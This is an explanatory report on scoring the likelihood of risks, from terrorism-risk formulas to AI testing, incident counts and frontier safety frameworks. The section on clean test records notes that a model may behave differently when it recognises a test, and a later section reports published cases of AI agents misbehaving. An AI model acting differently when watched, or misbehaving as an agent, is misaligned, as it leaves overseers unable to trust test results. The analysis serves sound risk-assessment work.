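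Simulation has weaknesses too. Suppose, as before, that harm from the customer-service agent's medical advice would cost £5 million, and that the board will accept at most a 1% annual chance of such a loss. The team thinks the probability is between 0.2% and 2%. If the simulation treats all values in that range as equally likely, the average is 1.1%, which is too high. If it spreads the values evenly on a logarithmic scale, the average is 0.78%, which is acceptable. The team knows the same amount in both cases, but the answer depends on a setting that many managers would never notice.

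A matrix handles this case no better. The range straddles ranks 3 and 4 on the tenfold scale, so the team would have to choose one, and the grid would not show the team's uncertainty. With a simulation, an analyst can at least try both settings and report that the decision depends on which one is used.

Krisper concedes that quantitative methods can also leave out an important factor, and that it may take years to learn whether an estimate was right. His group was still gathering evidence that its simulation method worked. His evidence therefore does not fully support his claim that quantitative methods should always be preferred, although his argument against doing arithmetic on arbitrary ranks is sound.

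The choice of method depends mostly on what is at stake. Jensen (2024), in *Seven Attributes of Risk Assessment Matrixes*, notes that nuclear power, aviation and other high-risk industries use probabilistic risk assessment because accurate probabilities matter so much there. Talbot complains that critics offer no alternative for routine tasks such as travel planning. Digital.govt.nz tells agencies to use approved quantitative methods if they have them, and otherwise a matrix with defined categories.

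A sensible compromise is to sort a long list of hazards with a logarithmic matrix, then estimate ranges for any hazard that is near an action threshold, could cause a disaster or is marked as poorly understood. This saves effort because most of the hazards are probably far from the threshold. But if a team underestimates a hazard's probability a thousandfold in the first sort, the hazard drops three ranks, and nobody will look at it again unless it is marked as poorly understood or a rule sends every possible disaster for closer study.

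## Scoring likelihood when an adversary chooses the attack

A likelihood rating for a deliberate attack can become wrong because of the protection it prompted. A burglar who finds a new lock may try the house next door, whereas strengthening one city's buildings doesn't make an earthquake more likely in another.

Suppose an attacker has the resources to attack only one of two targets. Target A is worth 100 to the attacker, and an attack on it has a 0.6 chance of success. Target B is worth 80, with a 0.5 chance. The defender then protects A.

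| | Expected gain from A | Expected gain from B | Attacker's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 × 0.6 = 60 | 80 × 0.5 = 40 | A |
| After | 100 × 0.2 = 20 | 80 × 0.5 = 40 | B |

If the defender loses what the attacker gains, the expected loss falls from 60 to 40. A risk register that rates each target separately would show A falling from 60 to 20, which is twice the real improvement. It might also still rate an attack on B "rare" because nobody has ever attacked B, even though B is now the attacker's best option.

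The defender could have done better by dividing the protection. Suppose the same budget can cut the chances of success by a total of 0.4, split in any way between the targets. Cutting A's to about 0.31 and B's to about 0.39 makes each worth about 31 to the attacker, who then gains nothing by switching. But if the attacker doesn't notice the new protection and attacks A anyway, concentrating it on A is better, with an expected loss of only 20.

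### Threat times vulnerability times consequence

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security adopted a formula for terrorism risk with one more factor than a matrix:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that an attack succeeds if it happens, and consequence is the loss from a successful attack. All three can be real quantities rather than ordinal scores, so multiplying them avoids the mistake made in calculating an RPN.

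Cox, whose theorems on risk matrices appear above, argues in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (2008) that the formula ignores correlations between its factors. Suppose a company guards a gate on half of all days. An intruder has a 10% chance of getting in on guarded days and 90% on unguarded ones, so the average is 50%. If the chance of an attempt averages 1% a day, multiplying the averages gives a 0.5% daily chance of a break-in. But intruders who watch the gate will come only when it is unguarded, so the real average is 0.9%.

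An analyst can correct this by using the 90% that applies when attacks happen. That still doesn't show what will happen if the company guards the gate every day, since the intruders may give up, bring better tools or try a window. The US National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) drew the same distinction. It accepted threat, vulnerability and consequence for breaking a problem into parts, but found their product inadequate for calculating terrorism risk. Conditional probabilities can capture how the factors depend on one another, but a simple product cannot represent how a choice that changes one factor affects the others.

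The committee did not object to every use of the formula. It judged the department's models of earthquakes, floods and hurricanes to be near the state of the art, because they rest on extensive data and analysts have checked them against events. Even in mature assessments of this kind, an estimate may be uncertain by a factor of 3 to 10 or more. The formula's basic assumption comes from probabilistic risk assessment. Norman Rasmussen, the nuclear engineer whose study of reactor accidents helped to establish the method, warned in 1976 that it treats failures as random, and that this is "surely not valid" for deliberate acts.

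The department often left out the factors that were hardest to estimate. Its emergency management agency, FEMA, set vulnerability to 1.0 for every applicant for a homeland security grant, partly because it lacked the staff to assess each one. In most of the programmes that used the formula, threat counted for 20% of the result and consequence for 80%, and consequence depended mainly on population. The committee concluded that FEMA was roughly using population as a substitute for risk. With this approach, officials don't have to guess what terrorists intend, but the result doesn't measure whether a grant would make a city harder to attack.

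Elsewhere the department reported its results too precisely. In an example for central Chicago, security improvements raised a protection index from 52.48 to 68.78, which officials described as a 31.06% decrease in vulnerability. The National Research Council committee could not tell whether that meant 31% fewer expected deaths, 31% lower expected losses or something else. If each index is accurate only to within 20%, the true values could be 63 before the improvements and 55 after, which would mean security had worsened.

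Returning to a matrix would not help. Rozell points out that the worst terrorist attacks are commonly also the least likely, and that analysts will rarely know how strong this correlation is. When severity and likelihood are negatively correlated in this way, a matrix can perform worse than a coin toss.

### When the attacker knows more than the defender

An attacker may also read the defender's risk assessment. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, imagine experts who rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. The attacker avoids the top two because the defender will be ready for them and the bottom two because they probably won't work, and carries out the third, so any ranking the experts produce will be wrong. If the attacker instead chooses whichever attack the experts rate most likely to succeed, any ranking will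 be right, even a random one.

Keeping the assessment secret does not solve the problem, because attackers can do their own research. In another of their examples, attack A has a 30% chance of succeeding and attack B a 60% chance, and both sides know this. A successful attack would kill a million people. The defender can reduce the deaths to 100,000 for one of the attacks, or to 200,000 for both. Under a conventional analysis, the attacker will choose B, so the defender should defend only against B. The table gives the expected deaths under three assumptions about what the attacker finds out before choosing.

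| What the attacker learns | Chance of A | Chance of B | Deaths, all defence on B | Deaths, defence split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 0% | 100% | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would work | 40% | 60% | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each would work | 30% | 42% | 342,000 | 144,000 |

The defender's figures of 30% and 60% are correct in every row, so better-calibrated experts would not help. In the second row, the attacker chooses A whenever the research shows that B would fail. In the third, the attacker chooses A if both would work and does not attack if neither would, so the chances add up to only 72%.

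Brown and Cox recommend robust optimization, which means choosing the defence whose worst result is least bad across all the attack probabilities that the defender can't rule out. Here that means splitting the defence, since it never leads to more than 144,000 expected deaths. But if the attacker learns nothing, splitting doubles the expected deaths from 60,000 to 120,000.

Records of past attacks can mislead for the same reason. Brown and Cox illustrate this with the invented figures below. The attacker knows which attacks used elite members, but the defender sees only the totals.

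| Attackers | Attack A succeeded | Attack B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |

B works about twice as often as A for both groups. The totals make the defender look four times as vulnerable to A only because the elite members nearly always chose it. If the defender strengthens its protection against A and the attackers switch to B, their success rate will roughly double.

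### The defenders' reply

Brown and Cox were criticizing a 2010 article by Barry Ezell and colleagues, who had called expected consequences "a useful first-order indicator" of terrorism risk. Ezell and his colleagues argued that every probability depends on what the assessor currently knows, so estimating the chance of an attack is no different in principle from estimating the chance of a flood. In a letter, Ezell added that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, that Brown and Cox had repackaged limitations his article had listed, and that their toy examples did not prove their methods would work on real problems.

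Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, answered that analysts cannot use information they don't have, and that one small counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. Both points are right, but a counterexample doesn't show how often the formula misdirects money among real ports and bridges, and Ezell's point about scale also applies to the alternatives. Cox favours models in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence and then chooses a defence, as in the two-target example. These models need numerical estimates of what the attacker wants, which the defender may also have to guess.

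The two sides also disagreed about whether experts can predict attacks. Ezell cited a US military forecasting system that aimed for 80% accuracy. Brown and Cox quoted an evaluation of that system, which found that a naive model could come close to the target mostly by predicting that whatever was happening would continue. Such a model would miss every new conflict, which is what a defender most needs to know about. But Brown and Cox overstate how poorly experts predict political events when they say that expert forecasts tend to be slightly worse than random guesses. They rely on a 2005 book by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose later forecasting tournaments found people who did considerably better than chance.

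### Scoring how hard an attack is

Some industries rate how difficult an attack would be instead of predicting what attackers will do. Under ISO/SAE 21434, the 2021 standard for cybersecurity in road vehicles, engineers rate the feasibility of each route of attack as high, medium, low or very low. One of the standard's suggested methods bases this rating on the time, expertise, inside knowledge, special equipment and access to the vehicle that the attack requires. An annex gives example points for each factor, with more points for a harder attack. The next table applies them to an invented attack in which the car stays the same.

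| Situation | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Access | Equipment | Total | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 4 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 0 | 21 | low |
| Confidential design details leak | 4 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 14 | medium |
| Someone also releases an easy tool | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | high |

The US Food and Drug Administration takes a similar approach to medical devices. In guidance issued in 2023 and revised in 2025, it says that historical data and modelling cannot establish the likelihood of a cybersecurity incident, and asks companies seeking approval to assess exploitability, meaning how easily someone could take advantage of a weakness. For devices already in use, its 2016 guidance sets exploitability against the severity of harm to patients. This is still a matrix with the likelihood axis relabelled, so range compression and disputes over borderline cases remain.

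A feasibility rating handles the two-target case better than a rating of "rare" does. An attack on B has a 0.5 chance of success whether or not anyone has tried it, so protecting A cannot make B's rating out of date. But the rating leaves out how much the attacker wants the target, how many attackers there are and what else they could attack. Two devices may be equally easy to break into even if only one is worth a ransom. A rating for one car also doesn't show whether an attack that took months to develop would then work on a million other cars.

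Skill and time are also poor measures of difficulty if software can supply both. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes how a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent in early 2025 to run an extortion campaign against 17 organizations in a month. A company that gave an attack six points because it required an expert would have to check whether it still requires one.

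### A small chance, tried 500 times

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If an AI model's safeguards stop 99% of attempts to misuse it, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| Tries | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 50 | 39% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 500 | 99.3% |

A team that rates likelihood per try might call misuse "unlikely", while one that rates it over a year would call it "almost certain". To keep the chance of at least one failure in 500 tries below 1%, the safeguards would have to fail less than once in about 50,000 attempts. The same arithmetic applies to a failure somewhere in a fleet of 500 aircraft, but the operator decides how many aircraft to fly, whereas the attacker decides how many times to try.

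Real attempts are rarely independent. If the safeguards have a 1% chance of containing a flaw that every attempt can exploit, and otherwise never fail, 500 tries are no more likely to succeed than one. But an attacker who learns from each failure may need far fewer than 500. The company can also limit the number of tries by spotting repeated attempts and closing the account, so anyone rating likelihood should state how many tries they assume. Even if an attacker gets past the safeguards, the later steps towards harm may fail.

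### A Bayesian network for AI-enabled cyber risk

Jackson and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, want to replace verbal likelihoods for AI misuse with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is a variable with several states and each arrow shows that one variable affects the probabilities of another. They criticize heat maps with high, medium and low ratings for relying on subjective interpretation and for being too coarse to show small changes in what AI can do.

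The case study is phishing, in which a deceptive message tricks someone into giving away information or opening something harmful. The network's nodes include the AI's command of language, the type of attacker and the quality of email filtering, and the outcome is whether an employee opens a malicious email. A much smaller network with invented numbers shows how the calculation works.

| Message | Share of messages | Passes the filter | Opened if it passes | Passes and is opened |
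|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing | 40% | 30% | 50% | 6.0% |
| Crude | 60% | 10% | 10% | 0.6% |

Employees open 6.6% of all messages. If a new AI model raises the share of convincing messages to 80%, the figure rises to 12.2%, without anyone having to judge whether "possible" has become "likely". The network can also calculate the probability of a cause from an observed outcome. If an employee has opened a message, there is a 91% chance (6.0 ÷ 6.6) that it was convincing. An analyst can also change one input at a time to see which defence would help most.

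The inputs would come from tests of AI models, attempts by hired testers to get past safeguards, incident records, studies of employees and expert opinion. Experts' estimates count as a small data set whose size depends on the experts' confidence, and real data then update them. Some evidence already exists. In one experiment that Jackson and colleagues cite, 54% of people clicked on a link in phishing messages that AI had researched and written. The rate was the same for messages by human experts and 12% for ordinary phishing. In the same study, an AI model recognized 97% of phishing messages with no false alarms.

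Turning such results into probabilities for a particular company is much harder, and Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that no standard method exists. They have built only small illustrative networks. Security firms' reports may exaggerate threats to increase sales, and experts often disagree about attacks that haven't happened yet. Nodes that allow only success or failure leave out partial successes. Nobody can fully check the network's predictions, because there is no set of known outcomes for intolerable risks. The researchers therefore suggest indirect tests, such as whether the network agrees with accepted models of how attacks unfold. Somebody would also have to keep revising the network's structure and numbers.

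The network still needs categories. Jackson and colleagues suggest that its final node could have the states "low", "medium", "high" and "intolerable", and they accept that where "intolerable" begins is a question for society, not statistics. They prefer networks to Monte Carlo simulation partly because simulation typically needs historical data. This advantage is smaller than they suggest, because analysts can run a simulation on ranges estimated by experts, as Krisper recommends.

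An analyst who uses a network of this kind can still make the mistake in the two-target example. If the company improves its email filter, the chance that an employee opens a malicious email will fall, but attackers may switch to another channel that the network doesn't cover. The arrows in a Bayesian network cannot form a loop, so the analyst would have to add the attacker's choice as a separate node that depends on the filter, or repeat the network for each round of attack and defence. Either way, someone must estimate how attackers will respond, and that person has less information than the attackers do.

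## Assigning likelihood to AI failures with no track record

Accidental failures should be easier to score than attacks, because attackers look for a weaker target when a company improves its defences. Scoring an accidental failure still requires a defined event, a count of the occasions on which it could happen, and conditions stable enough for old results to apply to new cases. A brake manufacturer usually has all three. It can define failure as a loss of hydraulic pressure, count the miles its customers drive, and keep making the same brake for years.

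The maker of an AI system may lack the information needed to estimate how likely a failure is. People use general-purpose models for things nobody listed in advance, so a company with a customer-service agent may list "wrong dose" as a failure and never think of bad advice about a gas leak. Exposure is unclear because one conversation may contain a single question or hundreds of actions. The model also changes with each update. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) compares the task to modelling a control system whose logic "could spontaneously rewrite itself during operation". An engineer can estimate the reliability of a power network from the failure rates of its generators, transformers and breakers, but a neural network doesn't divide into parts with known failure rates.

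### What a clean test record can prove

Suppose a company runs *n* independent tests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The next table applies this to a service with 100 million conversations a day.

| Tests without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures a day at that rate |
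|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 300,000 |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 3,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 100 |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 |

It therefore takes about three million clean tests to show that a rate is below one in a million, or about 4.7 million if one failure turns up. Even then, the service could fail 100 times a day. MIL-STD-882E generally counts a probability below one in a million as "improbable", but for a fleet it defines "frequent" as "continuously experienced", which is how an operator would see 100 failures a day. A team could rate the same fault "improbable" for one conversation and "frequent" for the whole service.

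A developer can automate three million tests, but making them independent is much harder. If the tests consist of 3,000 questions, each reworded 1,000 times, and the rewording never changes the result, the developer has effectively run 3,000 tests, and the bound on the failure rate is 1 in 1,000. If an automatic grader misses half of all failures, the developer needs twice as many tests to reach the same bound.

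A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 90% of the three million tests and behaves well in all of those, only the other 300,000 are evidence about ordinary use, and the bound rises to 1 in 100,000. If it recognizes every test, the clean record provides no bound. The company usually can't correct for this because it doesn't know what share of the tests the model recognized. After an update, the record applies to the previous model, so the company has to test again or argue that the new model is similar enough.

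Even a correct average can mislead, because every conversation runs on a copy of the same model and the copies can fail together. An average of 100 failures a day could mean about 100 every day, or none for 99 days and 10,000 on the next, when a news story prompts many people to ask a question the model gets wrong. A company that tested during the first 99 days would find no failures.

### How older software standards avoided the guess

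Engineers faced a milder form of this problem with ordinary software. The US Department of Defense concluded in MIL-STD-882E that estimating how often a single software function will fail is "difficult at best" and can't be done from historical data. Contractors instead rate how much control the software has, then combine that rating with severity to get a criticality index. The table shows the index for failures that could kill someone.

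| Control category | What the software does | Index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Autonomous | Acts without leaving time for safe intervention | 1 |
| 2 Semi-autonomous | Acts, but leaves time for an independent safeguard | 1 |
| 3 Redundant fault tolerant | Issues a command that someone or something else must complete, with several independent safeguards | 2 |
| 4 Influential | Informs an operator, who need not act to prevent an accident | 3 |
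| 5 No safety impact | Neither controls nor informs anything that affects safety | 5 |

The index determines how much checking is required. At index 1, the contractor must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. Index 2 omits the code analysis, index 3 also omits the design analysis, and index 4 requires only safety tests. If the contractor skips work required at index 1, the programme manager must either pay for it or seek formal acceptance of a "high" risk. A lack of evidence therefore raises the rating, whereas in an ordinary matrix a team that knows nothing about a failure can call it "unlikely".

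An AI system that sets the dose on a hospital infusion pump belongs in category 1 if it can change the dose before anyone can stop it, and in category 3 if a nurse must confirm every change and independent limits cap the dose. Choosing the category doesn't require estimating how often the AI makes mistakes. But a nurse who has approved hundreds of correct doses may stop checking them, which gives the system more control than its category suggests. The assurance work the index requires also suits programs that people can read. A neural network's behaviour depends on weights it learned in training, so reading its code reveals little about how it will choose a dose. The index still shows how much assurance the system needs, but not which checks would provide it.

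These categories are probably still in force, because NDIA slides link the standard's 2023 amendment to the reduction of civilian harm, not to software.

The 2006 edition of IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software, required manufacturers to assume a 100% probability for any software fault that could cause a hazard. Johner Institute, a consultancy for device makers, explains that some auditors applied this rule to every risk estimate, although a member of the working group said it was meant only for choosing a safety class. The 2015 amendment made that limit explicit: manufacturers still assume 100% when they classify software, but may use realistic estimates elsewhere.

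IEC's *Medical device software* (2015) sorts software into three safety classes. The manufacturer assumes that the software has failed and considers the protection outside it, such as a pharmacist who checks each prescription. If the remaining risk is acceptable, the software is class A. Otherwise, it is class B if the worst harm is a non-serious injury and class C if it is a serious injury or death. The class determines how much development work the standard requires.

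This works well for an AI system with no track record, because it directs attention to safeguards that people can inspect. But it can't be used to rank the systems in class C, because they all have the same assumed probability of failure. Johner Institute also points out that a 100% failure rate would make the risk of most standalone software unacceptable. It suggests that a manufacturer can assume a rate of at most 1% per use for new software if the developers followed good practice and their tests ran nearly all the code. That figure doesn't apply to language models, because a model runs much the same code whatever the question. A handful of prompts could run nearly all of it without showing whether the model's answers are right.

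NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025) describes a proposal to replace the three classes with two levels, the first roughly equal to class A and the second covering B and C. According to IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026), the new edition was still a draft in October 2026, and Critical Software cites an official forecast of publication in early to mid 2027.

AI researchers have borrowed the worst-case assumption. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) lists 57 ways a benchmark, a standard test for language models, can mislead people who rely on it. Each starts with a likelihood of 1.0, which falls only if the benchmark's makers have taken specified precautions. For example, developers who can run a benchmark as often as they like may tune their models to it. This failure has a severity of 0.8, so its initial risk is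 0.8. Restricting access cuts the likelihood by 70%, which leaves a risk of 0.24.

The starting point needs no guess, but the 70% comes from expert judgement. The method also multiplies the effects of precautions, so two that each halve the likelihood cut it to a quarter, even if both would fail for the same reason. Scorers also had trouble with the simpler question of which precautions a benchmark had taken. When five of the researchers separately judged 196 precautions for one benchmark, all five agreed on only 117.

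### What 272 experts estimated

A worst-case assumption cannot show which of many AI risks deserves attention first. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) addresses that question with a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. 214 experts completed all three rounds, which ran from September to November 2025.

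Each expert rated severity only for risks within their expertise, spreading 100 percentage points across five levels of harm over the next five years. The levels covered ten kinds of harm, two of which appear below.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None or minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
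| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the survey, told experts to use the highest severity level if a risk could cause several kinds of harm. The group's *Severity × Likelihood* explains that the mean severity is an average of the level numbers, weighted by their probabilities. These are the five risks with the highest means if organizations and governments take no additional measures against AI risks.

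| Risk | Experts in this area | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% |
| Power centralization | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% |

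The means are almost identical, but the highest chance of catastrophe is 1.7 times the lowest. This range compression happens because the average treats the steps between levels as equal. A risk that is certain to cause "substantial" harm has a mean of 3, and so does a risk with a 50% chance of negligible harm and a 50% chance of catastrophe. The first costs at most $100 million, while the second has an expected cost of at least $50 billion.

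The same problem affects the five risks in the table. If false information caused only financial harm, its 12.8% chance of catastrophe would contribute at least $12.8 billion to the expected loss, while all its other outcomes together would contribute at most $8.7 billion. The last level therefore matters more than the mean to anyone who cares about expected loss.

The levels are also wide. "Severe" covers both an accident that kills 100 people and one that kills nearly a million. A loss of $50 billion fits no level, because the researchers raised the threshold for catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion after a pilot, having learned that some of the risks might already cost more than $10 billion a year. They acknowledge the gap and note that different harms at the same level may not be equally bad. For example, permanent authoritarian rule over the world may be closer in severity to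 100 million deaths than to one million.

Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. They estimated that if governments and companies took "pragmatic" measures, five risks would remain above 10% and all 24 would remain at 5% or more. Saeri and colleagues described those measures only briefly, so the experts may have imagined different policies. The researchers use 10% only as a reference point and warn that small changes to the severity scale could move a risk across it.

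These probabilities also can't be added together, because the categories overlap. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". If 18 catastrophes each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one would be 85%. If one event would account for every catastrophe on the list, the chance of at least one would be only about 22%. The survey didn't ask for the chance of at least one catastrophe.

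Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as a summary of expert belief, not calibrated frequencies. The participants were specialists in AI risk, not people with a record of accurate forecasts, and earlier research found that such specialists often assign much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do. Some volunteered for the survey, perhaps because they were unusually worried. Different experts also rated different risks, so part of the gap between 12.8% and 21.5% may reflect who rated each risk.

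Forecasting tournaments have estimated likelihoods of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but for much larger catastrophes, in one case 800 million deaths instead of one million. Saeri and colleagues say their results agree with forecasting platforms within an order of magnitude. This is a loose test, because a figure ten times lower than 21.5% would be about 2%, and a government might reasonably respond to it very differently.

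### Bands and chains of estimates

Wisakanto and colleagues want assessors to explain how an AI system could cause harm before they estimate how likely it is. They adapt probabilistic risk assessment, which became prominent during the Apollo programme. An assessor starts with what the system can do, what it knows and what it can act on, and traces how these could lead to harm in society. The assessor then places the likelihood and severity of each scenario in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and records the evidence and assumptions. A workbook combines the results into a report card.

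Broad bands avoid some false precision, since few people could defend a 3.7% chance of an event that has never happened. They also resemble the logarithmic axes of a well-designed matrix. But uncertainty grows quickly when an assessor multiplies the probabilities of several steps. If harm requires three things to go wrong, each with a probability between 1% and 10%, the product lies between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000.

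That thousandfold range is the worst case, because errors at different steps can cancel out. If each true value is equally likely to fall anywhere in its band on a logarithmic scale, and the errors are independent, the middle 90% of results span a factor of about 46. However, the errors are probably not independent, because an assessor who is too optimistic about one step is likely to be too optimistic about the others.

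Other researchers put numerical estimates on each step. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, the study with the simulated experts, divides attacks into stages and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, the frequency of attacks, their chance of success and the damage. The same approach works for accidents, as in this invented chain for the customer-service agent's medical advice.

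| Step | Estimate | Cases left per year |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1 million | 1,000,000 |
| Customer asks about a dose | 1% | 10,000 |
| Answer is dangerous | 1% | 100 |
| Filter misses it | 10% | 10 |
| Customer follows it | 2% | 0.2 |
| Serious harm results | 10% | 0.02 |

The company should expect serious harm about once in 50 years. If each of the last three estimates could be three times too high or too low, the true figure could be between once in 1,350 years and about once in two years. Estimating each step separately shows the company which one to test, as a rating of "unlikely" would not have. To narrow the range, it can feed the filter dangerous answers and count how many get through. If this test puts the filter's failure rate at 10%, the range shrinks to between once in 450 years and once in five or six years.

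The chain can still mislead if its steps depend on each other. Suppose half of the dangerous answers sound convincing and the other half are crude. The filter misses 20% of the convincing answers and none of the crude ones, so it misses 10% overall. Customers would follow 4% of the convincing answers and none of the crude ones, or 2% on average. But only convincing answers get past the filter, and customers follow 4% of those, so the expected harm is twice the figure in the table.

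A chain also covers only the path somebody thought of. A company could correctly estimate the likelihood of every step that leads to a poisoned customer and still overlook a gas leak.

### Incident counts without a denominator

Incident records can reveal failures missing from the worksheet. Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026) that by 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. A team therefore can't rate agent misbehaviour "rare" because nobody has seen it, and each case may suggest a new line for the worksheet.

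The cases alone don't give a rate, because a rate also requires the number of tasks the agents carried out and the share of incidents OpenAI found and published. The figures below for both are invented.

| Tasks | Share of incidents published | Incidents per million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 100% | 1.9 |
| 1 billion | 100% | 0.019 |
| 1 billion | 1% | 1.9 |

The same 19 cases fit rates that differ a hundredfold, and the first and third rows give the same rate for very different reasons. Chance adds much less uncertainty, since a count of 19 would be consistent with an expected number between about 11 and 30 if incidents were independent and conditions stable.

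The cluster of incidents in May and June is hard to interpret for similar reasons. The agents may have behaved worse, they may have done more work, or OpenAI may have searched those months more thoroughly. To distinguish these explanations, outsiders would need to know how many tasks each model version performed, how OpenAI defined an incident and how it searched for them.

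## Risk matrices in AI guidance and frontier frameworks

Regulators and AI companies have to decide which risks are acceptable even when nobody has reliable failure rates. Their published guidance and policies show what companies must do or have promised to do, not what they do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of xAI, which had committed to share test results but released Grok 4 without a model card, where such results usually appear.

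### Probability and severity in official guidance

The EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, the two axes of a risk matrix. Companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models in the EU can follow a voluntary 2025 code of practice to comply with the Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that code covers "systemic risks", roughly the large-scale risks that only the most capable models create.

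Under Measure 3.4, companies must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk. They may give the estimate as a score, a matrix or a probability distribution, in words or numbers. The examples include a single word such as "moderate", a matrix cell in words such as "probability: unlikely" by "impact: high", and a numerical cell with a percentage range and a range of losses in euros.

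A numerical cell gives a regulator far more information than a verbal one, because two companies could use "unlikely" for very different probabilities, as official scales do. The same measure requires methods that are at least "state-of-the-art", and accepting an undefined word is hard to reconcile with that requirement.

Under Measure 4.1, companies decide whether a risk is acceptable mainly by looking at the model's capabilities. They define measurable capability tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. Adding risk estimates to the tiers is optional. Companies must also leave a safety margin, because testers may fail to bring out everything a model can do and safeguards may stop working. The decision must take the Measure 3.4 estimate into account, but the code sets no probability of harm above which a company must hold a model back.

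Companies must also judge whether the overall systemic risk is acceptable, and verbal ratings help little with this because they cannot be added together.

The code also calls for companies to forecast when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached so far. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that signatories considered combining their estimates into a forecast for the whole industry. Anyone can check such forecasts within a few years, unlike most estimates of catastrophic harm.

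The US standards agency NIST published an AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. It too combines the probability of an event with the size of its consequences, but it lets each organization decide how much risk to tolerate and doesn't prescribe a matrix. The accompanying playbook lists red-amber-green scales and simulation as options. NIST also warns that being unable to measure an AI risk doesn't make the risk either high or low, which is useful for teams that might otherwise rate an unfamiliar failure as "rare".

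ISO/IEC 23894, the international guidance on AI risk management from the same year, adapts ISO 31000 to AI. Organizations choose their own criteria and methods, so two companies can both follow the guidance and use incompatible risk matrices.

### NVIDIA's score from 1 to 64

*Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) describes NVIDIA's formula-based method, which applies from August 2025. The chipmaker also publishes AI models. It was not developing frontier models at the time but wanted to be able to spot dangerous capabilities in its existing models.

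The first stage rates each product from 1 to 5 on its intended use, its capabilities and its autonomy, and the highest rating becomes its category. Software that recognizes objects rates 1 for intended use in a shop but 3 in a hospital. An agent that acts without its user's approval is category 5 wherever it is used, and so is any frontier model. An independent committee must approve category 5 products, and the head of the business unit must approve category 4 products. Like the software control categories in MIL-STD-882E, this stage doesn't require anyone to estimate how often the product will fail.

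In the second stage, engineers score each hazard:

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

| Factor | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Frequency | very low 1, low 2, medium 3, high 4 |
| Duration | transient 0.5, intermittent 1, permanent 2 |
| Speed of onset | gradual 0.5, rapid 1, instantaneous 2 |
| Detectability | easy 0.5, hard 1, latent fault 2 |
| Predictability | localized 0.5, uniform 1, random 2 |

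This formula is close to a risk priority number. NVIDIA calls the first sum "severity" and the second "observability". But its severity score measures only how long a hazard lasts and how fast it arrives, not how many people it harms or how badly. The next table applies the formula to two invented hazards of the customer-service agent.

| Hazard | Frequency | Severity | Observability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
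| Erases customers' saved colour settings | high (4) | permanent, instantaneous (4) | easy, localized (1) | 16 |
| Gives advice that kills a customer | very low (1) | permanent, rapid (3) | hard, random (3) | 9 |

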